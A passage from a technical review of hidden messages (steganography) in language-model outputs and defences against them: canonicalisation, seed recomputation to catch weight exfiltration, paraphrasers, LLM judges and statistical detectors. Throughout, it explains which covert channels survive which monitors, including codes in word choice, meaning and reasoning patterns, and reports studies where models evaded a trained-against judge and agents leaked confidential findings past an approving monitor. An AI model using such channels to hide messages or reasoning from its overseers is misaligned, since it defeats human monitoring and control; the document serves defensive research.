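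However strictly the form standardises the wording, an agent can still hide information in its choice among valid answers. Tailor shows that a free choice among M acceptable plans can carry about log₂ M bits. For example, when two tools would do a job equally well, the choice of tool can carry one bit. Tailor removes the agent's choice with a tie-break rule based on public random numbers, but someone must specify which plans count as equally good. The method can also be slow. When Tailor's system required a cryptographic proof that every message followed the rules, each turn took a median of 27.5 seconds.

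An agent can also signal through the timing and length of its messages. *AgenticOS* reduces these channels by sending requests in fixed time windows and padding outputs to a standard size. Metere points out that one bit always remains, because the agent can choose whether to send anything.

### Choices that no rule can merge

Normalisation rules can merge only the choices that somebody has recognised as equivalent. Many other choices, such as which example to give or which sound method to use for a problem, change the content, so a fixed rule can't merge them, even though the reader might have been equally happy with either option. In Schulz and colleagues' knapsack test, the hidden values were encoded in which packings the model tried, and no reformatting would have removed them.

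Dimgba and Williams tested this limit on answers from two 7-billion-parameter models. Cleaning up the Unicode destroyed all 104 messages hidden in invisible characters, but left intact every message hidden in synonyms or in the choice among the model's most likely tokens. Removing those surviving messages requires a model that rewrites the text.

Closing one channel may also move the message to another. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) warns of network channels that adjust automatically to get past new filters. An operator should therefore apply all practical rules together and then measure the remaining capacity. The capacity estimate with a trusted model can be used for this. If the receiver gets only the normalised text, the estimate for that text is an upper limit on what all the remaining choices can carry together.

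### Recomputing the sampled tokens

Canonicalisation works the same way whoever the sender is. If the suspected sender is the software that samples the tokens, an auditor can also check its choices directly. A starting value, called the seed, determines all the software's random numbers. With the seed and a trusted copy of the model, the auditor can recompute which token the software should have chosen at each position.

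In the shop example, if the seed produces 0.30, untampered software writes "close", because 0.30 is below 0.48. If the text has "shut" at that position, something interfered with the draw.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) developed this check against attackers who control a company's servers and try to smuggle out a model's weights in its answers. The company logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate machine checks a random sample. Checking an answer is faster than generating it because the model can process every position of a finished text in one pass.

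The rounding differences between computers that disrupt hidden messages also make this check inexact. If the seed produces 0.4799, two honest machines may disagree about the word. Rinberg and colleagues found that only about 2% of tokens were this uncertain, but an attacker can hide information in those. If A(t) is the set of tokens that the check would accept at position t, a text that passes can carry at most

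Σ log₂ |A(t)| bits.

If two tokens are acceptable at 2% of positions and only one is acceptable everywhere else, the text can carry 0.02 bits of hidden information per token. In tests on the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the amount an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of what was possible without it, with a false-positive rate below 1%. Stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

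Harmless mismatches also make it difficult to decide when to raise an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found at least one in 41 to 87% of answers, depending on the model. When they used Rinberg and colleagues' rule as an immediate alarm, it went off on every stream of honest answers and never on an attacker who didn't know the seed. (Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence from many tokens.)

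Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead accumulate evidence over many answers. Suppose at most 10% of honest answers contain a mismatch too large for rounding to explain easily. Their monitor might multiply a score by 5.5 after each answer with such a mismatch and by 0.5 after each answer without one. On honest traffic the average factor is at most

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,

so the score doesn't tend to grow. If it starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts.

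This method caught the attacker who didn't know the seed in every trial, after a median of 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could restrict the changes to near-ties, and detection then depended on the model. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker sending 0.03 bits per token escaped detection for all 250 answers. At that rate, a 128-bit key takes about 4,200 tokens, or 3,000 words. The check can therefore make stealing a whole model impractically slow without preventing an attacker from sending out a password.

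It also depends on logs that nobody can alter, a checking machine outside the attacker's control, and a seed that the sampling software can't choose. If the software could choose the seed, it could try many until one produced a text with the right message, and every token would pass the check. The operator must also log the original tokens before normalising the text, or the two versions won't match.

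Recomputation can confirm only that the model would write this text with this seed, so it can't detect a code the model learned in training. If training has tied "shut" to the night guard's absence, the trusted copy has the same weights and gives "shut" the same high probability. The seed then selects the same word, and the check finds no discrepancy. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme offers no defence when leaking information is the model's intended behaviour.

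## Paraphrasing: what it removes and what survives

A paraphraser is a separate model that rewords a text while keeping its meaning. It can erase wording choices that no fixed rule covers. If Alice writes "On Friday the shop will shut early", the paraphraser might produce "The shop is closing early this Friday", and Bob can no longer tell whether Alice chose "shut" or "close".

How much this removes depends on how thoroughly the paraphraser rewrites and on what part of the text carries the message.

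### Encode, paraphrase, decode

The evaluation that Roger and Greenblatt designed has four steps.

1. An encoder receives a question Q and a random string of bits M, and writes an answer A₁ that responds to Q and hides M.
2. The paraphraser rewrites A₁ as A₂.
3. A decoder that knows the hiding scheme sees Q and A₂, but not A₁, and guesses M.
4. A judge scores the quality of A₁ and A₂.

In the fourth step, Roger and Greenblatt measured answer quality by having GPT-4 compare each answer with a reference answer and counting how often it preferred the new one. Without this check, a paraphraser could remove every hidden bit by deleting the answer, and an encoder could hide any amount of information in an answer that nobody would accept.

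The study tested six hiding schemes on 256 open-ended instructions and 254 mathematics questions. Two schemes adapted watermarks and changed the token probabilities of Llama2-7B-Chat. The other four used instructions to GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. In one of these, the model opened its answer with one of 16 stock sentences, a choice that can carry 4 bits.

To turn the decoder's success rate into bits, the researchers used the capacity formula given earlier, where n is the length of the message and f is how often it arrives perfectly. For a 4-bit message that arrives half the time, n is 4 and f is 0.5, so

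C = 4 − 0.5 × log₂ 2 − 0.5 × log₂ 30 ≈ 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits.

### What got through in 2023

Several schemes hid multiple bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. After paraphrasing, almost all of them carried less than 2 bits per answer. The mathematics answers were about 750 bytes long, so 2 bits per answer is just under 3 bits per kilobyte, the paper's headline figure.

The two schemes that leaked most both asked the model to hide a six-character code, such as a string of capital letters, wherever it could. In one story, the model used the code "NNOLMH" as a town's name, and the paraphraser rewrote the rest of the story but kept the name. A paraphrase should normally keep a town's name, and a weak model can't easily tell a planted name from one that is just odd.

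Roger and Greenblatt explain why such codes are hard to stop even with a good paraphraser. Suppose the paraphraser and the decoder each independently detect a hidden n-bit code in a fraction q of the answers. The code gets through when the decoder detects it and the paraphraser misses it, so the capacity is about nq(1 − q) bits per answer. If both detect a 30-bit code 90% of the time, the capacity is still about 30 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 2.7 bits per answer.

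They also had a model score each answer for suspicious content and penalised the most suspicious ones. This ruled out the blatant codes, but schemes that used less conspicuous answers still conveyed an average of 2 bits.

Paraphrasing reduced the score of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers to open-ended instructions by 8%, but on mathematics the loss was very small compared with the gap between the two models. However, the judge rated only how good the mathematical reasoning appeared and did not check the final answer. In one published example, the original answer contained an arithmetic slip and gave a probability of 1/20, which the paraphrase changed to 1/208 without comment. Both are wrong. An operator who paraphrases should therefore keep the originals, because a monitor that reads only the paraphrase may miss the sender's mistakes as well as its codes.

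### Tests on newer models

These models and hiding schemes all date from 2023. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, ran a harder test with Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained the model to summarise loan applications and, separately, to accept or reject an application after reading only its summary. In this artificial task, the right decision depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The summary never mentioned nationality but hid it in one of six ways. A reader using only the applicant's finances could be right about 70% of the time.

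The researchers then put 1,000 summaries of each kind through two paraphrasers. They instructed the mild one to keep every detail and the aggressive one to disrupt formatting, word choice, sentence structure and unusual characters. The table gives the share of correct decisions, which was 100% for every code before paraphrasing and would be 50% by chance.

| What carried the nationality | After mild paraphrasing | After aggressive paraphrasing |
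|---|---|---|
| Capital or lowercase headings | 100% | 61% |
| Numbered or bulleted lists | 96% | 74% |
| "Employment" or "job" | 84% | 38% |
| Active or passive sentences | 50% | 52% |
| Neutral summary, or a sceptical one with invented risk categories | 100% | 95% |
| Favourable or unfavourable reading of the same facts | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six codes. It kept 46% to 74% of the original's two-word sequences, so it often rearranged phrases without changing them. In the aggressive paraphraser's output, 68% to 84% of the two-word sequences were new. The share of new sequences is easy to compute, and an operator can use it to check quickly whether a paraphraser is changing much of the text.

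Headings and list markers survived a language model's rewriting, but the fixed rules described in the previous section would have removed both every time, with very little computation. It makes sense to normalise a text before paraphrasing it, so that the paraphraser only has to deal with what the rules can't remove.

The aggressive paraphraser damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, and 24% in the worst group, according to a model that compared them with the originals. For example, it turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones and "12 years" into "a decade and a half". The errors also shifted decisions toward acceptance. On 2,000 summaries with no hidden code, correct acceptances rose from 71% to 74% and correct rejections fell from 67% to 59%, because vague wording tended to obscure the high expenses that justified a rejection. Average accuracy fell by only three points, so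 an operator who checked only the average would have missed most of this change.

Anwar and colleagues planted these codes with training examples, and they point out that codes a model learns by itself may be noisier and easier to destroy. Their result shows that paraphrasing can fail on simple codes, but not how often it would fail on real ones. The result is consistent with the 2023 figure of 2 bits per answer, because each summary carried only one bit, but that bit was the whole secret in this task.

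Paraphrasing can reduce performance much more when models work together and exact content matters. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports on ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. Without paraphrasing, the agents fully succeeded in 15 of 40 attempts to build small programs. With a paraphraser between them, they succeeded in 4, and with a paraphraser that knew the context, they succeeded in 3. The drop is too large to attribute to chance, even with only 40 attempts per condition. Roger and Greenblatt had expected code to be harder to paraphrase than the texts they tried. Some hidden channels survived the paraphrasing.

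### What 3 bits per kilobyte allows

A chain of thought of 40 kilobytes is about 6,800 words long. At 3 bits per kilobyte, it can carry

3 × 40 = 120 bits

past the paraphraser. At the entropy measured for mathematics answers, the same text would have had room for about 25,800 bits, so paraphrasing removes more than 99.5% of the room.

Whether the remaining 120 bits matter depends on what the receiver needs. They are nearly enough for a 128-bit encryption key but far too few for a page of instructions. In Roger and Greenblatt's example, an AI that can read 100 kilobytes at once, at 2 hidden bits per kilobyte, receives at most 200 hidden bits, which is too few to explain how to exploit a complicated bug in an operating system. A single bit may be enough for agents that only need to know when to act together, and the two researchers say that a low capacity doesn't make that case safe.

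At about 2.3 bits per step, 120 bits would be enough for some 50 steps of hidden reasoning in the five-cup shell game if they all arrived, but an average rate can hide very unreliable delivery. When a scheme with 30-bit codes averages 2 bits per answer, the formula implies that about 8% of the codes arrive complete and the rest are useless. That is too unreliable for a model that must read back every intermediate value, but it can be enough for a sender who has hundreds of answers in which to pass on one password. An auditor therefore needs to know how the amount delivered varies between answers, as well as the average.

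Roger and Greenblatt suggest deciding how many hidden bits are acceptable by training models to carry out the harmful task while exchanging as few bits as possible, over an ordinary channel with no paraphraser. Suppose the models exchange a million bits in three days and still find no way to break into a secure operating system. If the defended system would let through a million hidden bits in a year, the developer has some reason to think that a year's leakage is tolerable. However, if the models weren't really trying, the test would make the limit look safer than it is.

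### Choosing the paraphraser

A paraphraser that can read the hidden code might preserve it, either by treating it as part of the meaning or by deliberately passing it on. Roger and Greenblatt therefore used a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to rewrite GPT-4's answers. They think a weaker model can paraphrase well because rewriting a good answer is easier than producing one. In their mathematics test, GPT-3.5's paraphrases kept almost all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5's own answers.

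Using a weaker model to paraphrase has a drawback that grows with the gap in ability between the two models. If the strongest model that an operator trusts not to share codes with the sender is several generations behind it, the paraphraser may not follow the reasoning well enough to restate it. Neither Anwar and colleagues' test nor the agent experiment described below used a weaker paraphraser, so they don't show how well one would have done. A paraphraser trained differently from the sender seems the better choice where one is available, since copies of a model tend to develop the same codes.

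The second design choice is what to tell the paraphraser. With the plain instruction, it keeps all the information in the text. A context-aware paraphraser also sees the question and keeps only what is relevant to answering it. One of the six schemes had the model begin by saying it was a chatbot of some age from 0 to 63, which carries 6 bits. A context-aware paraphraser should drop the age because it is irrelevant to the question, but a plain one should keep it. On the mathematics questions, context-aware paraphrasing removed nearly all the hidden information, except in the two schemes that leaked the most.

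A paraphraser that is given the question might answer it and ignore the text. This would remove the hidden bits but also lose the stronger model's insight. Roger and Greenblatt tested several methods that discard GPT-4's reasoning. In one, GPT-3.5 received GPT-4's final answer as a hint and wrote new reasoning. The context-aware paraphrases scored better than all of these, so the paraphraser was using what GPT-4 had written.

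The two researchers also sampled their paraphraser at temperature 1, so that the same text can be reworded differently each time. This seems wise, because a sender that could predict the exact rewrite could choose text whose hidden message would survive it.

In October 2023, having GPT-3.5 paraphrase GPT-4's output added about 5% to the price but 50% to the waiting time. Paraphrasing will also harm poetry and other writing that depends on exact wording, regardless of the paraphraser's price.

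### Paraphrasing inside a long chain of thought

When a model hides notes for itself, the operator has to stop it partway, paraphrase what it has written and let it continue from the paraphrase. The operator must also discard the model's stored activations for the original wording, or the model can keep using them.

If the reasoning is paraphrased after every kilobyte, each piece carries about 3 hidden bits into the next at the 2023 rate, which is still enough, in principle, for one state of the shell game. Paraphrasing more often leaves less room in each piece, but Roger and Greenblatt think it would be difficult to paraphrase only a few tokens at a time, and they don't directly address hidden notes within a short chain of thought. They evaluated single answers and expect the results to carry over to reasoning split into pieces, but they didn't test that.

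*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which the paraphraser rewrites the whole chain of thought so far after every step or every few steps. The paper calls a model paraphrase invariant if it behaves and performs about as well with this paraphrasing as without it. Such a model could hide only a few bits in its wording, provided the paraphraser is good. The paper cites the system card for Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that current models can tolerate some paraphrasing of their reasoning if they have been trained for it. Without that training, a model may do worse just because the rewritten text is unlike what it would have written.

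### In training or only in deployment

Besides removing codes, training with a paraphraser in place should counter linguistic drift. Schulz notes that a frozen paraphraser, one that doesn't learn during the training, will garble reasoning it can't understand. The model then gets worse answers, so training favors ordinary language.

The danger is that training rewards any code that survives the paraphraser, so with enough training the model may find one. Mathew and colleagues trained two models against a paraphraser meant to stop them colluding, and the models colluded anyway.

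Schulz suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only in deployment, so that any code the model has learned has never had to survive rewriting. If that training produces hidden reasoning, the developer can train with one paraphraser and deploy with a very different one, in the hope that a code that survives the first will not survive the second. Roger and Greenblatt similarly assume that the developer freezes the model's weights before training the paraphraser, so the model can't be trained further to get around it.

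Models that remember earlier exchanges weaken this plan, because they can adapt after deployment with no change to their weights. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents worked together over 60 rounds. One agent knew which of four findings was true and was told to keep it confidential, but the pair scored only when the other agent acted on it. By the end, the second agent identified the finding 98.8% of the time from messages that a monitor had approved. When a third Sol agent paraphrased the messages, accuracy fell to 45%, still above the 25% expected from guessing.

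In three other games, the paraphraser rewrote every message from the first round on. The agents learned more slowly, but after 60 rounds they reached accuracies of 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%, compared with 100% in matching games without it. Under the capacity formula with four findings (n = 2), an accuracy of 98.8% corresponds to 1.89 bits per message and 45% to 0.14, so introducing the paraphraser late removed 93% of the leak. When agents had practised with it, the channel still carried between 0.8 and 1.3 bits per message.

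This evidence comes from only three games, and the paraphraser was a copy of the agents. It was also not very accurate. The researchers judged that only 28 of 160 late rewrites preserved the facts of an original that had itself kept to the public report. Even so, a test that introduces a paraphraser after the agents have established a code probably overstates how much protection paraphrasing will give when agents have long memories. Such a test should run for as long as the agents will work together. Clearing the receiver's history reduced accuracy in all three games, so an operator who can do without that memory can also clear it as a defence.

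Developers can also keep reasoning readable without rewriting it. In tandem training, a frozen weaker model intermittently takes over writing tokens, so the stronger model does well only if the weaker one can continue its work. West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, found in three settings that this quickly suppressed the stronger model's private jargon, while its accuracy stayed above the weaker model's. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applied the idea to reasoning models. When the strong and weak models took turns writing whole steps after training, they did better on all four benchmarks than pairs whose stronger model had been trained in other ways.

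Neither study tested for hidden messages. A model could write steps that a weaker partner fully understands and still hide a message in their wording. Tandem training is therefore better evidence that the text is free of drift and jargon than that it is free of steganography.

### Why information carried by meaning survives

Suppose a user asks for an example of a city on a river, and eight answers would do equally well. The choice among them can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. These bits survive faithful paraphrasing, which may reword the rest of the sentence but can't replace Vienna with Budapest without changing what the text says.

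The general argument takes two lines. Let S be the meaning of the original text and T′ the paraphrase. If the paraphrase preserves the meaning, a reader can recover S from T′, so T′ tells the reader at least as much about the message M as S does:

I(M;T′) ≥ I(M;S).

If the sender put the whole message into the meaning, then I(M;S) is the whole message and all of it survives. However good the paraphraser is, it can remove such a message only by changing or dropping some of the meaning. This is why the last two codes in the loan test came through almost untouched. Anwar and colleagues say that these codes survive "by construction".

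In practice, an operator only needs to preserve the parts of a text's meaning that its reader needs. Context-aware paraphrasing can therefore drop a chatbot's age, but it can't drop an example that the user asked for, and a weak paraphraser may be unable to produce another that fits the rest of the text. Roger and Greenblatt give the starker case of a large prime number in cryptographic code. The paraphraser might flag the number as possibly hiding information but be unable to produce a new one. It might also flag the order of two function calls as a possible signal but be unable to determine whether they can be swapped without breaking the program.

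They propose penalising choices that are hard to check. The developer can mark a model down when it doesn't use the standard example, such as the first one in the Wikipedia article, or when its primes don't come from a common library. A commenter on Roger and Greenblatt's post compared this to the "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers" of cryptography, constants that designers take from an obvious source so that nobody suspects a hidden purpose. The rule suits constants and textbook examples but would work poorly for research, where an unexpected example may be the most valuable part of the text.

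Research on watermarks also supports this argument, because watermark designers want signals that survive rewriting and have tested which ones do. *PASA* (2026) ran watermarked texts through a paraphraser that replaced many words and, in the harder settings, reordered them. Ordinary watermarks, which favour certain tokens, became much harder to detect. The paper's own watermark, which depends on meaning, remained the easiest to detect in every setting where false alarms had to be rare.

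Such watermarks commonly use an embedding, which represents sentences as lists of numbers and places those with similar meanings close together. A secret key divides this space into regions, and the software generates candidate sentences until one falls in a permitted region. A paraphrase means nearly the same thing as the original, so it usually falls nearby. *SemTrace* (2026) doesn't use an embedding. It encodes each bit by making the text imply one of two factual statements, so a reader can check the bit from what the text claims.

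How well a watermark survives also depends on how the test paraphrases the text. *AliMark* (2026) notes that some common paraphrasers work on one sentence at a time and leave the structure mostly alone. *SemField* (2026) treats rewriting a whole document, which destroys the sentence structure, as the true test of a watermark based on meaning. For the same reason, an operator who wants to remove hidden information should paraphrase whole passages.

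Paraphrasing can also remove information hidden in a text's meaning. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) proposes a watermark that spreads similar sentences across different regions, and warns that a strong paraphraser could defeat it by moving a sentence into another region. In preliminary tests on translations, though, the paraphrases were often of poor quality. The loan summaries showed the same trade-off.

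A watermark is also easier to recover after paraphrasing than a message, because its detector only has to determine whether a certain system wrote the text and can add up weak evidence from every sentence. Suppose ordinary sentences fall in a permitted region half the time, and watermarked sentences still do so 60% of the time after paraphrasing. In 25 sentences, the expected difference is 2.5 sentences, about the size of the random variation. In 400 sentences it is 40, or four times the random variation, which is fairly strong evidence of a watermark. A sender of hidden messages can also take advantage of length by repeating a few bits throughout a long text, but can't send many bits this way. Watermark results therefore show that paraphrasing leaves traces, but they are little help in estimating how many bits of a message get through.

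In a chain of thought, the line of argument can itself carry hidden information. In *Conceptual Steganography*, Zhou and May (2026) found that information carried by patterns of reasoning survived ordinary paraphrasing better than information carried by particular words in all four models they tested. When they told the paraphraser which pattern to remove, the share of messages that arrived intact fell by 58 to 72 percentage points, but 20% to 41% still arrived. This defence requires the operator to suspect the right pattern first, and Zhou and May tested it with only one pattern, one set of science questions and three of the models.

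## Checking text with semantic monitors and statistical tests

Paraphrasing can destroy a hidden message, but it doesn't show whether there was one. To find out, an auditor has to examine the original text. The auditor can have a language model point out anything that seems out of place, or use a statistical test to compare the text with writing known to be ordinary.

### What a language-model judge notices

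Schulz and colleagues tested what their judge, GPT-5-mini, could detect by hiding random values in hundreds of existing answers, using one code at a time. The table gives the share of answers they treated as ordinary, meaning those that scored 3 or less out of 10 for suspicion.

| What the researchers changed | Full mathematics answers | Openings of chatbot answers | Full chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
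| Nothing | 94% | 95% | 99% |
| Number of spaces between words | 94% | 93% | 97% |
| Number of line breaks between sentences | not tested | 99% | 100% |
| Bold, italic or code formatting of single words | 91% | 76% | 64% |
| Interjections such as "Hmm." after sentences | not tested | 33% | 20% |
| Digits at the start | 4% | not tested | 2% |
| Animal names at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The judge flagged nearly every answer that began with stray digits or animal names. But it passed answers with odd spacing or line breaks about as often as unmodified ones, so a low score is not evidence that a text has no code hidden in its spacing or line breaks.

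This is partly because the judge's instructions were to ignore typos and other quality flaws. A program that counted double spaces would have found the spacing code at once. Synonym choices are even harder for a judge to notice than double spaces.

The wording of the instructions can also affect the results. Single-word formatting passed least often under the only prompt that mentioned hidden information, although those answers also hid more values than the mathematics answers did. Even answers with digits at the start averaged 1.8 under another prompt, which asked only whether the text looked like one particular calculation. An auditor should therefore try several prompts and test each on planted codes. Schulz and colleagues note that a judge given a description of one of these formatting codes could decode it, but an auditor rarely has such a description.

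A judge also becomes less useful once a developer has trained a model against it. During Schulz and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the judge's average score for the model that learned to hide messages fell from 2.6 to 1.1, about the same as for ordinary answers. An auditor should use a judge that played no part in the training.

### Strange reasoning that hides nothing

Some judges score whether a reader can follow the reasoning, but the measure varies between papers. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning behind the answer. *CLORE* (2026) has three commercial models estimate what percentage of a response is illegible or irrelevant to the task, so even a readable digression counts against the text. It averages their estimates to reduce the bias of any one judge.

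Text can also be illegible because of a technical fault. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose used GPT-4o to grade the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 wrote on 100 difficult science questions. The average illegibility score was 4.3, and some of the text was gibberish. In *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, nostalgebraist ran the same code but used a different hosting company for R1. The average fell to 2.3, and the share of responses scoring 5 or more fell from 35% to 0.5%.

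R1's answers improved too. The share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48% on the questions where the original reasoning had been least legible. This suggests the first company was running the model incorrectly. Jose agreed that faulty set-ups had contaminated the results, and added that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

An auditor who finds gibberish should therefore run the model on another system before looking for a code. Accuracy is also a useful clue, because a working code should help the model, whereas a fault usually makes its answers worse. But it isn't conclusive. Jose pointed out that illegible reasoning may help a model while still being worse than legible reasoning. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also describes difficulty reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits to what language-model judges can detect.

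Linguistic drift, such as o3's odd vocabulary, also causes false alarms. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studied it in three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Sullivan and Koller showed other models part of a chain of thought without the question and had them guess the answer it was leading to, rather than asking a judge for its opinion. They adapted this design from *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026).

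Two of the three models became harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning on written solutions. The third, which could already solve many of the problems, did not. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when reinforcement learning forces a model to discover new behaviour. If so, harmless but strange reasoning will be most common in models being trained on the hardest problems. However, the experiment used only one set of school mathematics questions.

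### Classifiers trained to find hidden messages

Steganalysis is the statistical detection of hidden messages. Researchers usually train a classifier on ordinary texts and texts they have hidden messages in, then test it on texts it hasn't seen.

Dimgba and Williams built a detector that used 17 measurements of each answer, most of them based on how well two small outside models could predict its tokens. They tested it on 104 ordinary answers and on versions of the same answers with hidden messages. In one code, a secret key determined which of the most likely tokens the software could choose, and each token carried one bit. The answers were about 64 or 256 tokens long. The other code used synonyms and carried only one to four bits per answer.

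Such detectors are commonly measured by the probability that they score a random text with a message higher than a random ordinary text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. This detector scored 0.99 on the token code and 0.73 on the synonyms. But when Dimgba and Williams set the threshold to allow about 1% false alarms, it caught only 51 of the 104 token messages and the one synonym message mentioned earlier. With a more sensitive threshold, the system stopped 72 synonym messages but also flagged 35 of the 104 clean answers.

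The token code was probably easy to detect because it hid one bit in every token. Pang and Bai measured only 0.8 bits of entropy per token in a Mistral model the same size as one of the two models used here, so such a code can hardly match that model's usual choices.

Jiang and colleagues report that three classifiers did no better than guessing on their high-capacity scheme. They used 1,000 ordinary texts and 1,000 with hidden messages, but each test covered only 400 of these. With so few, chance can move the accuracy by two or three percentage points, so a weak signal could easily have gone unnoticed. A better classifier, or one trained on more data, might also have found a signal, since the scheme has no proof of security.

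The field's standard tests are also dated. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* found that the five classifiers researchers most often use to test new hiding schemes date from 2019 and 2020. Researchers usually test on film reviews, tweets and news, and they have done little work on detectors based on large language models. A scheme said to "resist steganalysis" may therefore have evaded only old classifiers, on text unlike a chatbot's answers.

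### The limit on every possible test

A classifier may fail only because it is weak, but even the best test has a limit. A test's advantage, which is its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate, can't exceed the total variation distance between the distributions of texts with and without hidden information. That distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same set of texts.

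Pinsker's inequality, which Yan and Murawaki use in their security analysis, relates this distance to the divergence D:

distance ≤ √(D / 2).

Here D is in nats, which use natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Divergences add up over independent texts. If each text contributes ε nats, then n texts contribute nε, and

advantage ≤ √(nε / 2).

With ε = 0.001 and n = 100, the limit is √0.05, or about 0.22. An auditor who accepts false alarms on 1% of batches without hidden messages can therefore detect at most 23% of the batches that contain them, even with unlimited computing power and exact knowledge of both distributions. An advantage of 0.9 would require at least 1,620 texts.

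The formula protects only a careful sender. In the earlier example, the sender who used four tokens equally often has a divergence of 0.25 bits (0.17 nats) per token. After a dozen tokens, the formula gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out. Reusing random numbers in several texts also removes the protection, because the texts are no longer independent.

### The square-root law

Most senders do not achieve perfect security, and the amount of information they can safely hide grows only with the square root of the text's length. To hide twice as much at the same risk, they need four times as much text.

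Suppose Alice normally writes "close" 90% of the time and "shut" 10% of the time. She hides a bit in a small fraction r of these choices, at places that only she and Bob know, and there she uses each word half the time. Her overall rate of "shut" rises from 0.1 to 0.1 + 0.4r. For small r, the divergence per choice is approximately

(0.4r)² / (2 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.89r² nats.

The divergence per choice grows with the square of r, the fraction of choices Alice uses, so halving r gives Willie only a quarter as much evidence per choice. Over N choices, she hides rN bits and the total divergence is 0.89r²N. To keep that total at 0.1 nats, which limits Willie's advantage to 0.22, she must set r to about 0.34/√N. She can therefore hide about 0.34√N bits.

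| Choices between "close" and "shut" | Bits Alice can hide | Expected extra uses of "shut" | Normal random variation in uses of "shut" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 34 | 13 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 335 | 134 | 300 |

With a hundred times as much text, she can hide only ten times as much information. If she kept using the same fraction of choices, the extra uses of "shut" would grow in proportion to the length of the text, while the random variation would grow only with the square root of the length, and Willie would eventually notice.

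An auditor therefore does better to combine all of a sender's texts than to test each one separately. But the law holds only if Alice cannot correct her overall rate of "shut", for example by using the word less elsewhere, and Willie knows what her rate would be without a message. If he is wrong about that rate by half a percentage point, a million choices will produce 5,000 unexplained uses of the word, far more than the 134 that carry the message.

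### Most alarms are false when messages are rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when few texts contain messages. Suppose one text in 10,000 has a hidden message, and the detector catches 90% of messages and raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary texts. Among 10,000 texts, the auditor can expect 0.9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. The share of alarms that are true is

0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%.

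For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 11,000. Confirming a rate that low would take about 33,000 ordinary texts with no alarms. Dimgba and Williams observed one false alarm in 104 clean answers, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 5%. Schulz and colleagues' judge scored between 1% and 6% of untouched answers above 3, so it could raise up to 600 false alarms per 10,000 texts.

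Published scores can hide this problem because hidden messages are far more common in test sets than in real traffic. In Dimgba and Williams' main test, three-quarters of the texts contained a message. Their detector scored 0.89 on F1, a measure that combines the share of messages caught with the share of alarms that are true. They point out that a rule that flagged every text would have scored 0.86.

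A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, about 45% of the texts that both detectors flag will contain hidden messages. But two classifiers that use similar measurements will often misjudge the same texts, so the improvement may be much smaller. Combining a judge with a statistical test is more promising.

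The auditor can also count alarms per sender. An innocent sender should cause about one alarm in 100 texts, while a sender that hides messages in 20 of 100 texts should cause about 19. But a harmless habit of style can also set off the detector repeatedly, so many alarms are a reason to investigate but don't prove that the sender is hiding messages. Decoding a message would be much stronger evidence.

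### The missing sample of ordinary reasoning

Everything so far assumes that the auditor has ordinary text for comparison. A trusted copy of the model can produce as much as the auditor wants if the suspect is the software that samples the tokens. But if the auditor suspects the model itself, a copy has the same weights and may use the same code to hide information.

Anwar and colleagues call the problem circular. To assemble a sample of innocent reasoning, the auditor must know which reasoning is innocent, the thing the test is supposed to determine. Another model's reasoning isn't a reliable replacement, because normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods. A classifier usually also needs examples of the hidden code, and nobody has examples of a code that a model may have invented.

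There are partial substitutes, each with its own weakness.

- **An earlier checkpoint**, which is a copy of the model saved before the suspect training. A classifier will probably distinguish the two versions easily, because training also changes a model's length, methods and vocabulary for legitimate reasons. It makes more sense to compare only choices that shouldn't depend on ability, such as "close" or "shut" in the same context. If the model had already learned the code when the developer saved the checkpoint, the comparison will miss it.
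- **A parallel training run** without the suspected penalty. Sullivan and Koller found that reinforcement-learning runs of the same model on the same data can drift in different directions. In two of their three models, the runs had more trouble reading one another's reasoning than fine-tuned copies did. A single comparison run could therefore make harmless drift look suspicious, and the developer would need several to learn how much runs normally differ.
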